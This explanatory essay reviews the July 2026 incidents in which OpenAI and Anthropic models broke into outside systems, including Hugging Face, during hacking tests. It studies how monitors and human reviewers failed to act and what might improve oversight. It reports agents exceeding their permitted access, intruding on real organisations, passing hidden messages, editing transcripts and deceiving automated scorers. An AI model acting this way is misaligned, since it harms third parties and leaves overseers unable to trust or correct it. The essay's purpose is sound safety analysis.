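In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Both companies published dated accounts, so readers can compare when the behaviour was recorded with when somebody noticed it. The OpenAI dates below come mainly from its August technical report, and the Anthropic dates from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

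| What the records contained | Who noticed, and when | What prompted the look | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left messages for one another (12 May) and gained internet access (by 26 May) | An OpenAI team, late May | Not stated | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the messages |
| The agents gained administrator access to an internal service (26 June) | OpenAI responders, 27 June | An alert from a security tool | They investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
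| Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable (4 July) | OpenAI responders, 5 July | A monitoring alert | They took the service offline and closed known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| The agents broke into Hugging Face (11–13 July) | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | At OpenAI, an alert on 19 July about other activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July |
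| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations (from April) | Anthropic, 23–24 July | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July |

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion about eight weeks after its first observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The dates suggest that in June, failing to act on signs mattered more than missing them. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to a particular test and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. They then advised that stopping the test was not required.

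OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. They may have attributed the alert to the test, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers. Security analysts would call an alert caused by expected activity a benign trigger, but this activity was not benign. A trace viewer that made the activity easier to see would not have helped much, because the responders had already seen it.

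By 5 July, the team from late May and the responders from 27 June had both seen agents exchanging messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the matter as a security problem and had the service repaired, and the tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating an alert about agents inside its own systems. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. The alert came on 19 July. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already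 replaced two of the credentials.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone had read some of the most important records. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team came to see the messages in late May or whom the team told. It also doesn't say whether anyone opened the agents' transcripts between 8 and 19 July.

The gap is larger in Anthropic's case, where the earliest incidents date from April and the transcripts had existed for about three months when the review began. In all four runs of one incident, the model had written in its reasoning that the target was a real system. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly, but it does not say whether anyone had opened these before the review. If nobody had, the remedy is to read more transcripts, but more reading of the same kind would achieve little if someone had opened them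 and noticed nothing.

Anthropic's review also gives a rare indication of how often such problems occur. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. On those runs, the hypothetical monitor in the example above would flag about 2,820 harmless runs along with five or six of the runs with break-ins. The true rate may be higher, because the review may have missed some break-ins. Outside organisations can't be relied on to catch what reviewers miss, since neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity.

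### Monitoring and stopping

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to catch this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so it is no longer a fair test of the monitor. The claim also comes without a false alarm rate. A monitor that would have alerted staff in July might also alert them about hundreds of ordinary hacking tests.

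An alert must also lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The new rule should help when responders are unsure or busy, but it would help less when they quickly reach a wrong explanation, as may have happened in June. In the worked example, if a company paused every flagged session until a person cleared it, all 90 flagged problems would stop at once, along with 1,998 harmless sessions. Pausing would give reviewers more time but wouldn't improve their judgement, so a reviewer who still caught only 60% of the problems would later release 36 of the 90.

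### Monitors that point to evidence

Besides flagging a session, a monitor could show the reviewer the few log entries that matter, which might save time and raise the reviewer's hit rate. This only works if those entries exist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate, and most of the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than misbehaviour. Still, the log often contains entries a monitor could show, though in more than a quarter of these runs it apparently did not.

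Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can find such entries in software projects and coding sessions. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 cases each:

- In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description. The monitor has to identify choices in the finished code that the remaining description doesn't settle.
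- In the second, they changed what the code does in ways that the existing tests don't catch. The monitor has to find where the code departs from its description.
- In the third, a real user had objected to something a coding agent decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues also designed a way to organise the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software, without a language model, splits a trace into small units and records where each came from. It then groups each user request with the agent's actions and the results that followed. For the Lisbon booking, this could group the request for free cancellation with the choice of room and the page text from step 19, but not with the folder of scanned documents, which does not appear in the trace.

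On average, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 50% of the sessions with a real objection when they used the original record, and in 56% when they used the organised record. The best result was 61%. For the changed code, the organised record helped the models find the right place much more than it helped them understand what they found. Their average score for finding the place rose from 0.41 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for explaining what had changed rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. In the coding experiment, some human participants also saw evidence of a defect without realising what it meant.

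Long records were harder for the models too. Sun and colleagues examined three models more closely. When these models read the original record, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third. The organised record raised the share in the longest third by about 11 points. Every case contained something to find, so these scores don't measure how often a monitor would send a reviewer to look at something harmless.

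They also measure language models, not the people who would use the pointers. Suppose a monitor points to the right evidence for 56% of the real problems in the review queue, and the reviewer then catches 80% of those. If a wrong pointer draws attention away from the problem, so that the reviewer catches only 40% of the rest, the overall hit rate is

0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.40 ≈ 62%,

which is hardly better than the original 60%. If wrong pointers do no harm and the reviewer still catches 60% of the rest, the hit rate is 71%. An experiment with human reviewers would therefore need to include wrong pointers as well as right ones.

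Five demonstrations suggest what a good pointer could look like. In one, an agent checked its connection to an outside service, and the check passed. The monitor found that the agent had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, so it told the user that the connection was unverified. A reviewer can confirm a statement like that quickly. But the researchers adapted the demonstrations from known problems, so the results don't establish how often the monitor would find an unknown one.

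### Keeping reviewers able to review

A company can also change the reviewer's working conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing capable agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and skills that the work requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to AI agents. They list possible countermeasures in six groups:

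| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Choosing what people decide | Limits on what an agent may do alone; review of related actions together; automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement |
| Measuring the reviewer | Planted errors; tracking whether reviews get shorter as approvals stay constant; later audits of past decisions |
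| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging fluent but wrong text; learning to recognise one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Roles | Competent reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work and whose employers reward careful checking |

Mitchell and colleagues assembled the list from earlier research and added a few ideas of their own, but did not test it on people who review agents. The evidence for the items is uneven. Planted cases and periods of manual work have experimental support from other settings, while the proposal to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise is new. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measurements can mislead because staff may start to aim for good scores. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a trace open for longer.

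Rotation may keep safety reviewers alert, but each handover is a chance to lose knowledge. OpenAI's staff already failed to pass on what they knew about the agents' messages.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that tools can't make up for exhausted reviewers or badly assigned roles. The OpenAI case gives this some support, since some of the problems involved who knew what and who decided whether a test could continue. OpenAI's planned changes include clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

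Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smooth accounts. This is a hypothesis, but a monitor that learns from reviewers' verdicts, like the security software that copies analysts' past decisions, could go wrong in a similar way.

### Which earlier findings carry over

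Most of the evidence on how people monitor comes from other work, so each finding needs a separate judgement.

| Earlier finding | Does it hold for safety review? | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more targets when targets are rare | Probably, when reviewers clear a long queue quickly | Does it hold when they spend five minutes or more on each trace? |
| People check automation less after it has worked well | Probably, for the monitor as well as the agent | How far does expecting misbehaviour protect safety staff? |
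| Frequent false alarms weaken the response | Probably | Does pausing by default prevent this, or do people start clearing alerts automatically? |
| Reviewers need to know what is normal and allowed | Almost certainly, since a hacking test resembles an attack | How much of this knowledge can a display supply? |
| A sensible-looking process creates false confidence | Probably | Do safety specialists resist it better than other people? |
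| Reviewers detect more of the kinds of problem that trainers plant | Probably, for problems that somebody can describe in advance | Do planted cases distract reviewers from new kinds? |
| Summaries and warnings help people who are not experts | Of limited relevance, since most safety reviewers are specialists | Would the same summaries help specialists or hide what they need? |
| Users approve most requests and seldom open the record | A poor guide, since reading records is part of the job | How often do safety staff read traces that no monitor has flagged? |

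A high volume of sessions makes several of these problems worse. Participants in the trace-reading experiments judged six to nine tasks each, and most of the experiments lasted an hour or two. A reviewer with the queue above has 2,088 sessions to review in a month, and would have little time for the slow, careful reading that seemed to help in the coding experiment.

A more basic difference is that an agent that benefits from passing a review has a reason to leave things out. A gauge does not hide its own fault, and neither the hotel page nor the aquarium's prices changed in order to deceive a reader. The workers who checked a model's moral reasoning noticed a missing step much less often than a false statement. The result about omissions therefore probably applies to reviews of such agents too, perhaps with a lower detection rate.

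The Hugging Face incident adds direct evidence that agents may interfere with the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to mislead an automated scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. Separating the recorded actions from the model's commentary protects a reviewer only if the agent can't write to the record, so software outside the agent's reach should keep at least one copy.

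The models' written reasoning was more useful in these incidents than the earlier reading experiments might suggest. In those experiments, people who read solutions to maths problems could barely tell which sentence had influenced another, but a reviewer doesn't need to trace such links when an agent writes that its action is probably unauthorised. OpenAI found that its agents were very explicit about trying to deceive the scorer. However, the known incidents may make models look more candid than they are, because investigators who search the reasoning for admissions will mostly find runs that contain them.

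Safety reviewers also have training, tools and time that an ordinary user lacks, and they expect to find problems. This should help them understand unfamiliar terms and judge whether an action was normal. But expertise may not be enough. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that AI-assisted auditors with full transcripts scored an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. This was not significantly above chance. The security analysts who judged past cases from their own workplace did better, but they had long experience with its systems.

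### The case for machine readers

The strongest argument for having machines do most of the reading is that there is too much for people to read. One person would have needed 11,750 hours to review Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at five minutes each. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it started, so software must have done most of the reading, although the company doesn't describe its method. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days at OpenAI to review more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. Spending ten seconds on each message or file would have taken 194 hours, which is more than three people can work in six ordinary working days. They used automated classification for much of the analysis.

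Hugging Face used an AI model to investigate the attack, which meant reconstructing about 17,600 recorded actions, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

Software is also needed for speed, because only software can read every step as it happens. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. A reviewer working through a month-long queue in order would probably have reached those records after the damage was done. In the long term, OpenAI wants monitors to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Software can also reread old records whenever somebody thinks of a new question, which is how Anthropic found its incidents from April.

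Boredom doesn't affect AI reviewers in the second hour of a watch either. They can miss things in long records, as the AgentMonBench results show, but a company can run them again, or run several different models, with little extra staff time.

### The case for human readers

A monitor detects only the kinds of behaviour it has been set up to detect. OpenAI staff learned from the July incident which behaviour to add, and the company then improved its monitor. In the spring, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages weeks before the company understood that such messages could matter. The company doesn't state whether software alerted the team to the messages, so this doesn't show that people find new problems first. But someone had to recognise that the behaviour was unusual, and later that it was dangerous.

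People also need to check how accurate the monitor is, because another language model may make the same mistakes. When Wijk and colleagues looked closely at their message classifier, they found it especially unreliable at distinguishing two of the agents' aims, so they combined these categories in their results.

Some questions require more judgement than flagging does. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs two of the three investigators, wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The aim would be to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. Outsiders can also reach conclusions that would embarrass the company, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They say that OpenAI made no undisclosed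 removals that were important to their conclusions.

These arguments support different amounts of human reading. Checking a monitor, investigating serious incidents and deciding whether to stop a test take far fewer hours than reading every trace. But reviewers who read only flagged sessions would gradually forget what an ordinary session looks like, which they need to know to judge the flags. Reading a small random sample of unflagged sessions would help them remember, even though most samples would contain no problems.
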